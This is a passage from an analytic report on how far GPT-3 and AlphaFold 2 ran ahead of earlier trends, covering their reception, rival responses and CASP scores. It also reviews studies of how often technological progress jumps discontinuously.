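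Specialists elsewhere disagreed about whether larger models would help. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each built a model several times larger than GPT-2, which suggests that they expected some benefit from size. But in 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues concluded from the 1.5-point gain on LAMBADA that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this conclusion and responded with GPT-3's 8-point gain on the same test.

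The sceptics were right that returns diminish. Under a power law, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) emphasises, each extra unit of data or compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. But the sceptics wrongly assumed that small improvements in the loss would bring only small practical benefits.

GPT-3 surprised even Gwern, an enthusiast for large models. He had expected the next model to have closer to 100 billion parameters. He had also thought, despite the scaling-law papers, that the results of Turing-NLG and similar models showed the scaling curves starting to bend. His admission deserves some weight, since hindsight bias would have made him remember being less surprised.

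Forecasters had tried to predict progress in language models, but with a badly chosen question. Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* attracted 33 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 39.6. The official result was 50.1 (lower is better), so they were too optimistic about the models the question covered. GPT-2, the model that mattered, beat their forecast with a score of 35.8 that year, but the question's rules must have excluded it. Metaculus users broadly expected much larger models in early 2020, but they had no question about few-shot learning or arithmetic.

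*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 259 questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that the site's users had expected more AI progress than occurred. Such tallies can mislead about surprise, as the Penn Treebank question shows, because a forecast can count as too optimistic in a year when language models improved faster than forecasters expected.

### The first reception

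The GPT-3 paper initially made little impression. Gwern describes "remarkably little interest from researchers" and some dismissive comments. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic GPT-2 user who ran a bot built on it, called the paper disappointing within days of its publication.

He complained that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. He thought GPT-2 was the real advance, because it showed how much size could do before people knew. He doubted that GPT-3 learned anything from the examples in the prompt, since nobody who can add should need 50 solved sums to recognise addition. He also found the benchmarks tedious and thought the paper had given its best result too little attention. Given the definition of an invented word, GPT-3 had used the new word correctly in a sentence in all six attempts, but Brown and colleagues hadn't tested this on a larger sample.

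One reader replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that a larger model would have more impressive and general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed it. nostalgebraist agreed that existing trends had continued but found this unremarkable. Another commenter listed eight tests on which GPT-3 seemed to make a sudden leap, but nostalgebraist thought most of the leaps were noise. He was probably right about some of the smaller tests. Noise cannot explain the leap on three-digit sums, because that test had 2,000 problems and a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points.

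Opinion changed when people could use the model. In June 2020 OpenAI opened a commercial API that let approved customers send text to GPT-3 and pay for its replies. Gwern says that the public finally took some notice then. The press had noticed by July, when *The Independent* described a "mind-blowing" tool that could design websites. According to Mind Matters (2020), the newspaper also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hype "way too much" and said that GPT-3 still made "very silly mistakes". The AI Index (2021), an annual review of the field, dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, about two months after the paper. The model had not changed in those two months, so the new attention must have come from access and from the examples that users shared.

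By October, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities were meeting to discuss what GPT-3 meant. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. One said the improvement with scale "feels like a law of physics". Another called GPT-3 "completely alien" and thought it was the first system for which asking about human-level general intelligence was not silly. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on GPT-3, so they may have been more impressed than their colleagues.

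### Rivals, ChatGPT and the delay

Other groups took about a year to build models of similar size. Participants in the October workshop had guessed that OpenAI might have a lead of six to nine months. Ganguli and colleagues count the models with at least 100 billion parameters that developers announced after GPT-3 and find a spike about a year later. The developers included Huawei, Baidu and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some may have finished training their models well before announcing them.

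Gwern had predicted in 2020 that few organisations would change their research plans and that an arms race was unlikely. He thought Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling. The announcements of 2021 showed that others followed sooner than he expected. Universities were much slower, mainly because of the cost. In early 2022 the largest language model that anyone could download for free had 20 billion parameters. AlexNet, by contrast, had cost a few thousand dollars to train, and a single researcher could beat it within a year.

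The months in the table run from the publication of the paper in late May 2020.

| Response | When | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens its API to approved users | June 2020 | Less than 1 |
| Press coverage of GPT-3's abilities | July 2020 | 2 |
| Several groups announce models of similar size | Around mid-2021 | About 12 |
| OpenAI ends the API's waiting list | November 2021 | 18 |
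| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 |
| Google announces Bard, a rival chatbot | February 2023 | 32 |
| Governments hold an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 41 |

ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could type a question and get a conversational answer, drew a far larger response than GPT-3 had. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google followed with Bard two weeks later. The Bletchley summit, where world leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, took place almost three and a half years after GPT-3, whereas South Korea's government had responded to AlphaGo in less than two months. In the report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and say that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer.

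The delay was partly because GPT-3 was less capable than ChatGPT, which ran on an improved successor that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback to answer requests helpfully. ChatGPT still surprised specialists who already knew about GPT-3. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning experts expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer simple factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 could do these things within months. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Forecasting contests from 2021 onwards also produced large underestimates of AI progress.

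Limited access explains some of the early delay, but not the last year of it. OpenAI removed the API's waiting list in November 2021, and in January 2022 it made models that follow plain instructions the default. For most of 2022, a curious person could therefore sign up and use something fairly close to ChatGPT, but few did compared with the number who came later.

Ease of use is the most likely explanation for the rest. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so users often had to invent a document in which the answer they wanted would come next. nostalgebraist had complained that finding the right prompt took effort and that, for a practical task, he would rather spend a few days preparing data for fine-tuning. ChatGPT removed most of that work, was free and could use earlier messages in a conversation. OpenAI improved the model and the interface and lowered the price within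 a short period, so the timing cannot show how much each change contributed.

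## AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, 2018 to 2024

AlphaFold 2 was about five years ahead of trend at the 2020 CASP contest, though any figure from two to eight years is defensible. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in the 2018 contest, was less than two years ahead. Specialists in the field accepted the 2020 result almost immediately, even though it left some of them without the problem they had been working on.

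### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but they usually have to crystallize the protein and fire X-rays at it, or image frozen copies with an electron microscope, to find its shape, which can take years. Because the sequence determines the shape, a program should in principle be able to calculate it from the sequence.

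Researchers started CASP because they couldn't trust earlier claims of success. Lupas and colleagues recall that people reported rapid progress in the early 1990s, but some of them may have been "predicting" shapes they already knew. CASP's organisers therefore collect sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has published yet. Entrants typically have three weeks to send in a prediction, and the judges compare it with the measured shape without knowing whose prediction it is. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* adds that most CASP proteins are harder to predict than a newly measured protein picked at random.

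To calculate GDT_TS, a program lays the predicted shape over the measured one. It then finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its measured position, and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are one or two ångströms apart.

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If 50% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 81. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale:

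| GDT_TS | What the prediction gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Almost nothing (largely random) |
| About 50 | The overall shape |
| About 70 | The overall shape and the local structure |
| Above 80 | More and more of the details |
| Above 95 | As much as a model built from experimental data |

Experiments have errors too, so even a perfect program would rarely score 100. The organisers' report on the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), treats scores above 90 as competitive with experiment.

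### Progress before AlphaFold

A program can copy most of a protein's structure from a close relative whose shape is known, but the hardest proteins in CASP have no such relative. Predictions for these proteins were essentially random in 1994. The *New York Times* headlined its report on the second contest "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores rose over the next few contests but rose little between 2002 and 2016.

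Researchers made progress by using evidence from evolution. When a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one of the charges may make the protein unstable unless a second mutation reverses the other. A program can therefore line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for positions that tend to change together, because those amino acids are probably in contact. With enough correct contacts, it can work out the protein's shape.

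Predicting which amino acids touch from which ones change together worked badly for years. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. Only a little over 20% of the predicted contacts in those years were real, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' report on the 2018 contest. Newer statistical methods considered all the pairs at once, which removed many of the false contacts. The best group's figure rose to 47% in 2016 and, with deep neural networks, to 70% in 2018.

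### From the 2018 system to AlphaFold 2

The first AlphaFold was based on this work. It reduced the aligned sequences to statistics about pairs of positions and passed these to a convolutional network, the same kind of network as AlexNet. For every pair of amino acids, the network predicted the probability of each possible distance between them. AlphaFold then turned these probabilities into a score that was lowest when all the distances were plausible, and adjusted the shape step by step to reduce it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered his own program, reports in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that DeepMind had planned a more complicated way of assembling the shape and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

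In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call AlphaFold 2 "entirely different" from the first AlphaFold. It takes in the aligned sequences themselves instead of statistics about them. It uses attention, a technique from language models such as GPT-3, to give more weight to the sequences that seem most informative. It then makes a rough map of distances and uses the map to weight the sequences again. This lets the network ignore sequences that don't belong in the alignment. It can also pick up patterns that involve three or more positions, which pairwise statistics miss.

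DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, using the error in the final shape to adjust every weight. Training in the older systems only improved the predicted distances, and those could contradict each other. For example, a network might predict that atom A is 5 ångströms from B, B is 5 from C, and A is 20 from C, which is impossible. A separate step then had to find a shape that fit the distances as closely as possible. AlphaFold 2 produces atom positions directly and feeds its result back in several times to refine it.

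AlQuraishi's 2018 CASP entry had already used end-to-end training, but it did poorly, partly because it made much less use of related sequences. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he guessed that the switch to raw sequences was AlphaFold 2's most important change, though DeepMind had revealed so little that he wasn't confident in his ranking of the changes.

### The 2018 result

AlQuraishi measured the first AlphaFold's lead by comparing the best average scores on the hardest proteins in each contest. AlphaFold made about 1.8 times the usual progress between contests. Since contests are two years apart, that is about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. Yang Zhang's group came second and improved by almost exactly the usual amount.

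He told readers to take the comparison with "a mountainful of salt", because "usual" meant the average of only two gains, in 2014 and 2016. The 2014 gain was tiny. The 2016 gain was about as large as AlphaFold's, so a forecaster who expected the same gain again in 2018 would have been about right.

The 2016 gain drew few headlines, if any. AlQuraishi was certain that an academic group with AlphaFold's result would not have had the same coverage, which he attributed partly to DeepMind's publicity. The two gains were similar in size but were covered very differently, so press coverage is a poor guide to the size of these jumps.

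The 2018 lead was also narrow in that AlphaFold made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. AlQuraishi thought academics would probably have combined Zhang's method for assembling shapes with the distance predictions of another researcher, Jinbo Xu, and might have reached a similar level by 2020. That fits a lead of a little under two years.

### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Jumper and colleagues report that it scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 domains (parts of proteins that the judges scored separately) and above 70 on 87. According to AlQuraishi, three of the five failures were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring parts affect their shape. Scientists had measured the other two with a technique that often captures proteins with no single fixed shape.

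The judges rank groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for that protein. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0, an average of about 2.7 per domain, and the next group's added up to 90.8, an average of about 1.0. These totals can't show how many years ahead of trend AlphaFold 2 was, because they compare a group only with that year's other entrants.

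The judges found the 2020 proteins the hardest so far, as a doctoral student in Oxford's protein informatics group reported in *CASP14* (2020).

Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a protein from a single-celled organism but had failed for almost a decade to work out its shape. When another judge wondered whether the unknown group was cheating, Lupas's team entered the protein in the contest, since nobody could have looked up the answer. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough for the team to make sense of the data. The next best entries had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help.

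### Years ahead of AlQuraishi's forecasts

AlQuraishi's expectations are the most detailed record of what a specialist thought before 2020, but he wrote part of it down only afterwards.

In December 2018 he wrote that the average score on the hardest proteins might reach about 85 in four years if progress continued at AlphaFold's faster pace, but he warned that there was no real reason to believe that pace would last. AlphaFold 2 reached about 85 on such proteins in 2020, two years early.

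After the 2020 contest, he said that in 2018 he had expected a median score of 70 to 90 by 2022, which is close to what he had published. He said he had also expected that most proteins would not score above 90 until the late 2020s, but admitted that he "never wrote it" down at the time. If "late 2020s" means the 2028 contest, AlphaFold 2 came eight years earlier than he expected.

Some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 article as a correct prediction, but AlQuraishi insisted that it was not. His later account is believable, because hindsight bias would have led him to remember an earlier date. He had also written in 2018 that people were leaving the conference "a bit too optimistic", because a laboratory like DeepMind enters a field only once. Still, the eight-year figure comes from his memory alone, and he wrote it down in the week he was most astonished.

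Just before the contest results came out, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved and guessed a median of around 80, which was still too low.

### Years ahead of CASP's trend lines

CASP's charts provide a rough check on these figures. The best scores on the hardest proteins were around 40 in 2016 and a little over 60 in 2018, according to Lupas and colleagues. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the 2020 figure at about 85. The best score therefore rose by roughly 20 points and then by roughly 25. If the 20-point gain was 1.8 times the usual progress, the usual rate was about 5.6 points a year.

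As with ImageNet, the size of the jump depends on the scale. The distance to a perfect score fell from 60 points in 2016 to 40 in 2018 and 15 in 2020, which are drops of 20 and 25 points. The fall from 40 to 15 is 1.415 halvings, or about 0.708 a year, compared with 0.292 a year from 2016 to 2018 and a usual rate of about 0.148 a year.

| Earlier rate of progress | Years ahead, in points | Years ahead, in halvings |
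|---|---|---|
| Usual rate before AlphaFold | 25 ÷ 5.6 − 2 = 2.5 | 1.415 ÷ 0.148 − 2 = 7.6 |
| Rate from 2016 to 2018, including AlphaFold | 25 ÷ 10 − 2 = 0.5 | 1.415 ÷ 0.292 − 2 = 2.8 |

The halvings are more informative this close to the top of the scale, and they compare more fairly with AlexNet's four years, which also comes from a logarithmic scale. The range of 2.8 to 7.6 years has a midpoint of about five, as does the range of two to eight years from AlQuraishi's forecasts. The two ranges aren't fully independent, because the table uses his factor of 1.8.

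Which row to use is a matter of judgment. By AlQuraishi's measure, 2016 and 2018 were consecutive jumps, so under AI Impacts' rule the faster rate becomes the new trend. That favours the lower row. But much of the 2018 jump was DeepMind's work, so the upper row is better for measuring how far DeepMind had moved ahead of everyone else.

Two other choices would raise the figures. If experimental error makes 95 the highest realistic score, the halvings give 3.5 to 9.1 years. If the trend starts in 1994, scores for the hardest proteins had risen by no more than about 20 points in 22 years, which would put AlphaFold 2 at least 25 years ahead of the trend. That rate was already out of date by 2018, so the 25-year figure mostly reflects how long the field had made little progress.

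Extra computing power probably explains only some of the lead. AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for several weeks on 128 of Google's AI chips, a lot for a university but not a surprising amount for the task. There was no sudden supply of new training data either, since laboratories were not publishing protein structures at an increasing rate. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to simple new ideas and half to very good engineering, which depended on a team that could test ideas quickly.

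### The ImageNet comparison

Many people called the 2020 result the "ImageNet moment" of protein science, but AlQuraishi disagreed. He defined an ImageNet moment as the first time deep learning beats older methods and makes a field take notice, and he thought a 2016 paper by Xu's group came closest to that. He considered AlphaFold 2 so much larger an advance that the 2012 ImageNet result was "incremental" beside it. He wrote that AlphaFold 2 was more like having ImageNet's 2020 accuracy in 2012.

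He overstates the difference in size. AlphaFold 2 removed about 62% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on the hardest proteins, and AlexNet removed 36% of the previous winner's errors. But AlphaFold 2's improvement, spread evenly over the two years it took, was 39% a year, hardly more than AlexNet's. His comparison with 2020 also implies an eight-year lead, the same as his remembered forecast, so it isn't separate evidence for that figure.

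The main difference is that AlphaFold 2 came close to the limit of what the contest could measure, while AlexNet still made many mistakes that later networks removed. Biologists could also use AlphaFold 2's predictions straight away.

Xu has a fairly good case. His group's *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* describes a network that predicts all of a protein's contacts at once, much as a vision program labels the pixels of an image. Its design came from the network that won ImageNet in 2015. In the group's tests, the protein network beat the best existing methods "by a very large margin", and by 2018 the leading groups in CASP were using similar networks.

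The contest organisers, however, credit the 2016 jump in contact prediction mainly to better statistics. They say entrants were already testing deep networks that year, but the networks took time to mature and clearly caused a jump only in 2018. So Xu's paper introduced the method that the field adopted, but 2018 was the first contest in which everybody could see it winning. Either date supports AlQuraishi's main point, because deep learning had already taken over by 2020.

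### Who expected it

Specialists' plans are good evidence that they expected slower progress. CASP's organisers had added a category for refining rough predictions in 2008 because they assumed that programs would need to simulate physical forces to position the atoms accurately. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded after the 2020 contest that this assumption was wrong. The Oxford student had chosen protein structure prediction as a doctoral topic believing that a solution was years away, and now wondered whether to change topic.

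Some specialists expected a deep learning method to win in 2018, but not DeepMind's. Xu had published a network that predicted distances a few weeks before the results, and AlQuraishi recalls talk that Xu's network would come first. Lupas and colleagues wrote that "no one" was prepared for the 2020 results.

Forecasters on Metaculus were more optimistic, at least about the long run. From early 2019 they gave a more than 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031, though AlphaFold 2 did not meet the question's strict definition of one. They were probably surprised that AlphaFold 2 came as soon as 2020, but the forecast is consistent with a wide range of expected dates, so we can't tell from it how many years early they would have considered that.

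The developers had better information. They could test the program on proteins whose shapes were already public, and it gave each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues describe one part of a large enzyme whose first prediction scored 37.5. After they changed how they prepared the sequences, the confidence score rose to 79.7. Comparison with the measured shape later showed that the GDT_TS had risen from 16.6 to 76.2. The team could therefore find and fix bad predictions without seeing the measured shapes, and must have known that most of the others were good. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a forecast of its GDT_TS results, so outsiders can't tell how far they exceeded its hopes.

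### The dispute over "solved"

At the 2020 conference, the organisers declared that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of single proteins. AlQuraishi agreed, and sensed that most attendees did too. He noticed more mixed reactions on Twitter among people who worked further from the subject, though one might expect the most resistance from researchers whose work had become obsolete.

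Part of the argument was about what "protein folding" meant. It can mean predicting the final shape of one protein, of several proteins bound together, or of a protein that switches between shapes. It can also mean explaining how the chain folds. AlphaFold 2 did only the first of these, and it needed the sequences of related proteins. Critics also objected that a program which predicts a shape doesn't explain it. Lupas and colleagues dismissed this objection as semantics, but they agreed that much of the larger problem remained unsolved.

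AlQuraishi's definition of a solution is more useful, because later results can test it. He calls a problem scientific if nobody knows whether any approach will solve it, and engineering if competent people know what to build, however hard it is to build. In his view, AlphaFold 2 had turned almost everything on the list into an engineering problem, except the folding process itself. He predicted that going from single proteins to complexes would be easier than solving single proteins had been.

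The organisers had used similar language in their report on 2018, writing that the new methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape, provided that enough related sequences are known. Predicting the overall shape correctly requires a score of only about 50. Two years later the standard for "solved" was some 40 points higher, and AlphaFold 2 met it.

AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough that a disagreement with experiment did not always mean the prediction was wrong. DeepMind had listed a coronavirus protein among its weaker results, partly because one long loop differed from the experimental structure. The Oxford student later added that a new experimental structure of the protein had a loop much closer to AlphaFold 2's. Another laboratory found a mistake in its own structure after comparing it with the prediction.

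### How quickly others responded

Rivals had caught up with the first AlphaFold by the next contest, in 2020. DeepMind had explained the 2018 method in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and the best academic groups had adopted its main ideas. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that several groups had passed its 2018 scores, and that automatic servers, some free for anyone to use, had roughly matched the best 2018 results.

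AlphaFold 2 was harder to copy at first. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's 2020 talk was "almost entirely devoid of detail". David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, built RoseTTAFold using related ideas and published it in July 2021. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code the same week, so other groups could then run it themselves.

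The months in the table run from 30 November 2020, when CASP released the results.

| Response | When | Months after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers declare the single-protein problem largely solved | At the conference | 0 |
| Baker's group publishes RoseTTAFold | July 2021 | 7 |
| DeepMind releases AlphaFold 2's code | July 2021 | 7 |
| DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory open a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures | July 2021 | 8 |
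| The database grows to more than 200 million structures | July 2022 | 20 |
| Entrants using AlphaFold methods greatly improve predictions of complexes | 2022 contest | About 24 |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | October 2024 | 46 |

Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, shared half of the Nobel Prize, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. AlQuraishi had written in December 2020 that DeepMind "may one day nab their first Nobel prize" for AlphaFold 2. In mid-2024, Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science so far.

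Biologists outside the field were interested from the start. In a Twitter poll that AlQuraishi ran in 2020, around 80% of respondents said they were pretty or very excited about AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and about 10% were unimpressed. People who follow a protein researcher on Twitter are not typical biologists, but the result is consistent with how quickly the method spread afterwards.

### Later contests

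Scores for single proteins have barely moved since 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, by the CASP organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), reports a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, probably because experimental error now limits scores for most proteins. It does report fewer bad predictions in 2024. The judges' *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group got the overall fold right for every protein that year.

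Predictions of protein complexes improved enormously in 2022, as AlQuraishi had predicted, and the organisers attribute this directly to AlphaFold methods. Most entrants in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, and the best groups did only slightly better than AlphaFold 3, released that year, did alone. Antibodies bound to their targets were still difficult, and predictions were poor for three of the eight in the contest. Deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting the shapes of RNA, probably because far fewer RNA structures are known and available for training. Predictions of proteins that switch between shapes were also weak, so that problem, described in 2020 as "engineering", was still difficult.

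CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau and focused the 2026 contest on the areas where deep learning still did badly (*17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, 2026). Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result. The rankings compare teams with one another and don't measure how much closer the field has come to experimental accuracy on complexes.

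## How often technologies and AI benchmarks jump ahead of trend

Some technologies have jumped more than a century ahead of trend, but none of the four AI results was nearly that far ahead. The best estimates put AlexNet, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 one to five years ahead. AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend before AlphaGo, but it reached that level in several steps.

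### AI Impacts' study of past technologies

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend. It collected many of them by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty, and found others by searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. For each suggestion they took up, researchers looked for something measurable with a historical record, and they dropped many for lack of data. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they chose the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. By 2020 the study covered 37 trends (38 in its final tables), including ship size, book production and the strength of chess programs.

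For each new record, a researcher judged what the trend had been up to then. The researchers nearly always chose between a straight line and an exponential curve, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. They classed jumps of 10 to 100 years ahead of the trend as moderate and bigger ones as large, and marked jumps that clearly broke with the trend as robust.

Grace reports that ten events caused large, robust jumps and five caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, and often more than a hundred, but she did not judge them robust.

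The George Washington Bridge in New York was one of the ten. According to Korzekwa (2020), the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 to 564 metres between 1826 and 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

Another jump came from superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material could do this had risen by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin, which AI Impacts puts 140 years ahead of trend. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

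Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but ImageNet fits the pattern, since errors kept falling at a faster rate after AlexNet.

The study included two AI trends, ImageNet and computer chess, and found no jump of ten years in either. AlphaGo would not have produced one, because AI Impacts compares each record with the one just before it, and AlphaGo's large total gain came in several smaller steps. Against a trend of 200 Elo points a year, the Fan Hui version was about 3 years ahead, the Lee Sedol version added 2.6 years, Master nearly 5 and AlphaGo Zero about 1.

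### Estimating a frequency

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the share of technologies that jump by a century, because people had suggested these trends for looking jumpy. It is also unclear what a fair sample of trends would be, since anyone can invent a measure that contains a jump. AI Impacts gives the example of the rate at which a shop delivered seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household discovered that it was the cheapest.

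The forecaster Nuño Sempere described the same problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He had heard about the steamship *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so he could learn little from it about how common such jumps are.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) covers 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. Its classifications are personal judgements, based mostly on reading Wikipedia. It concludes that 19 of the 50 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. It classes 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the list. Aviation is one of these because of the Wright brothers (*Added techprior database*, 2020).

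Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. This guess has some support, since a member of AI Impacts replied that the group had studied seven of the technologies Sempere had rated as plausible big jumps and confirmed three. But the group had chosen those seven because they looked promising, so the share among the rest is probably lower.

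To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump, counting from 1750 for the older ones and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance a year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology ever jumps gives 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and a 2% chance each year if it does, partly because GPT-3 might have been one. He admitted he had no principled method for this adjustment.

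Several readers objected to that use of GPT-3. One argued that OpenAI had simply spent more money to move along a known curve, and that AlphaGo was a similar case. Another answered that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps also came from sudden spending.

Sempere's 10% estimate is the best available starting point for an unfamiliar technology, but it depends heavily on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles. It also doesn't cover jumps of four or five years, the kind AI has had.

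### The size of ordinary records

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied records of every size. They began with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as quickly as possible, because its records are plentiful and reliable. They had 1,731 world records in 25 categories. For machine learning, they had 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, but no benchmark had more than 13.

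In both cases, each new record tends to improve on the last by less than the one before. The typical size follows a power law, where t counts the improvements so far:

typical size of improvement t = A × t^β

For benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla measured the size of an improvement by the change in ln(error ÷ (1 − error)), which behaves much like the logarithmic scale when errors are small. They estimated β at about −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first, compared with about an eighth in speedrunning, where β is about −0.93. They gave each benchmark its own A but assumed that these values are similar, which lets them forecast benchmarks with only a few records.

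To test the model, they hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it. The average error was 16.93%, compared with 24.04% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because every hidden result was a new record, so it was bound to be wrong. Their speedrunning test was fairer because they predicted the record eight weeks ahead, whether or not anyone had broken it by then. The model's error on that test was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for no change.

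The sizes of individual improvements roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 1, so around 2% should be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most one improvement in fifty is ten times the typical size. Such improvements are rare on a single benchmark, but there could still be about 30 among the 1,552 in their data.

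AlexNet improved the ImageNet score by 0.57 on Erdil and Sevilla's scale. That is about four times the 0.14 their model predicts for a typical second improvement, well short of ten times, and the model gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of a second improvement as large as AlexNet's. AlphaFold 2's gain on the hardest proteins was about three times the usual gain before DeepMind entered CASP. GPT-3's gain on the word-prediction test LAMBADA was 16 times the previous gain with examples in the prompt and 6 times without them, but the previous gain was tiny. AlphaGo can't be placed on this scale because Elo isn't an error rate.

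Erdil and Sevilla's model leaves out lasting changes of pace like the one after AlexNet, and they couldn't tell whether improvements shrink according to a power law or an exponential. Researchers' habits may also make progress look smoother than it is. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that networks came to depend on heavily. The paper that introduced it cut the best ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%, probably because the researchers stopped improving their system once they had the record. A company with more to gain from a big lead might keep improving its system.

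### When records arrive

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined the timing of records across 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. In every field, records came in bursts separated by long standstills. The more attempts had failed since the last record, the more further attempts it usually took to set the next one.

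If every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, records would quickly become rare. A result in the top 10% would take about ten more attempts to beat, and the next record about twenty. Yin and Wang found that records arrive faster than this, as did Erdil and Sevilla. Yin and Wang's explanation is that some attempts start afresh while others refine one part of the current best solution, so a new record can lead to a run of small improvements.

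They also found that participants in a series of programming contests set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution as when they couldn't. Sharing may partly explain why rivals beat AlexNet, whose code was public, sooner than they matched AlphaGo.

Yin and Wang counted attempts rather than years and didn't measure how large the records were, so their results can't show how often AI gets ahead of trend. But the results suggest that forecasters should expect more records soon after a breakthrough and shouldn't assume that a long standstill means one is due.

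Whether the pace has changed can also depend on the measure. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models choose AI experiments. It found a statistically significant change in December 2025 in the trend for how efficiently models used computing power, but the apparent change in the performance trend on the same date was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

### Google DeepMind's review

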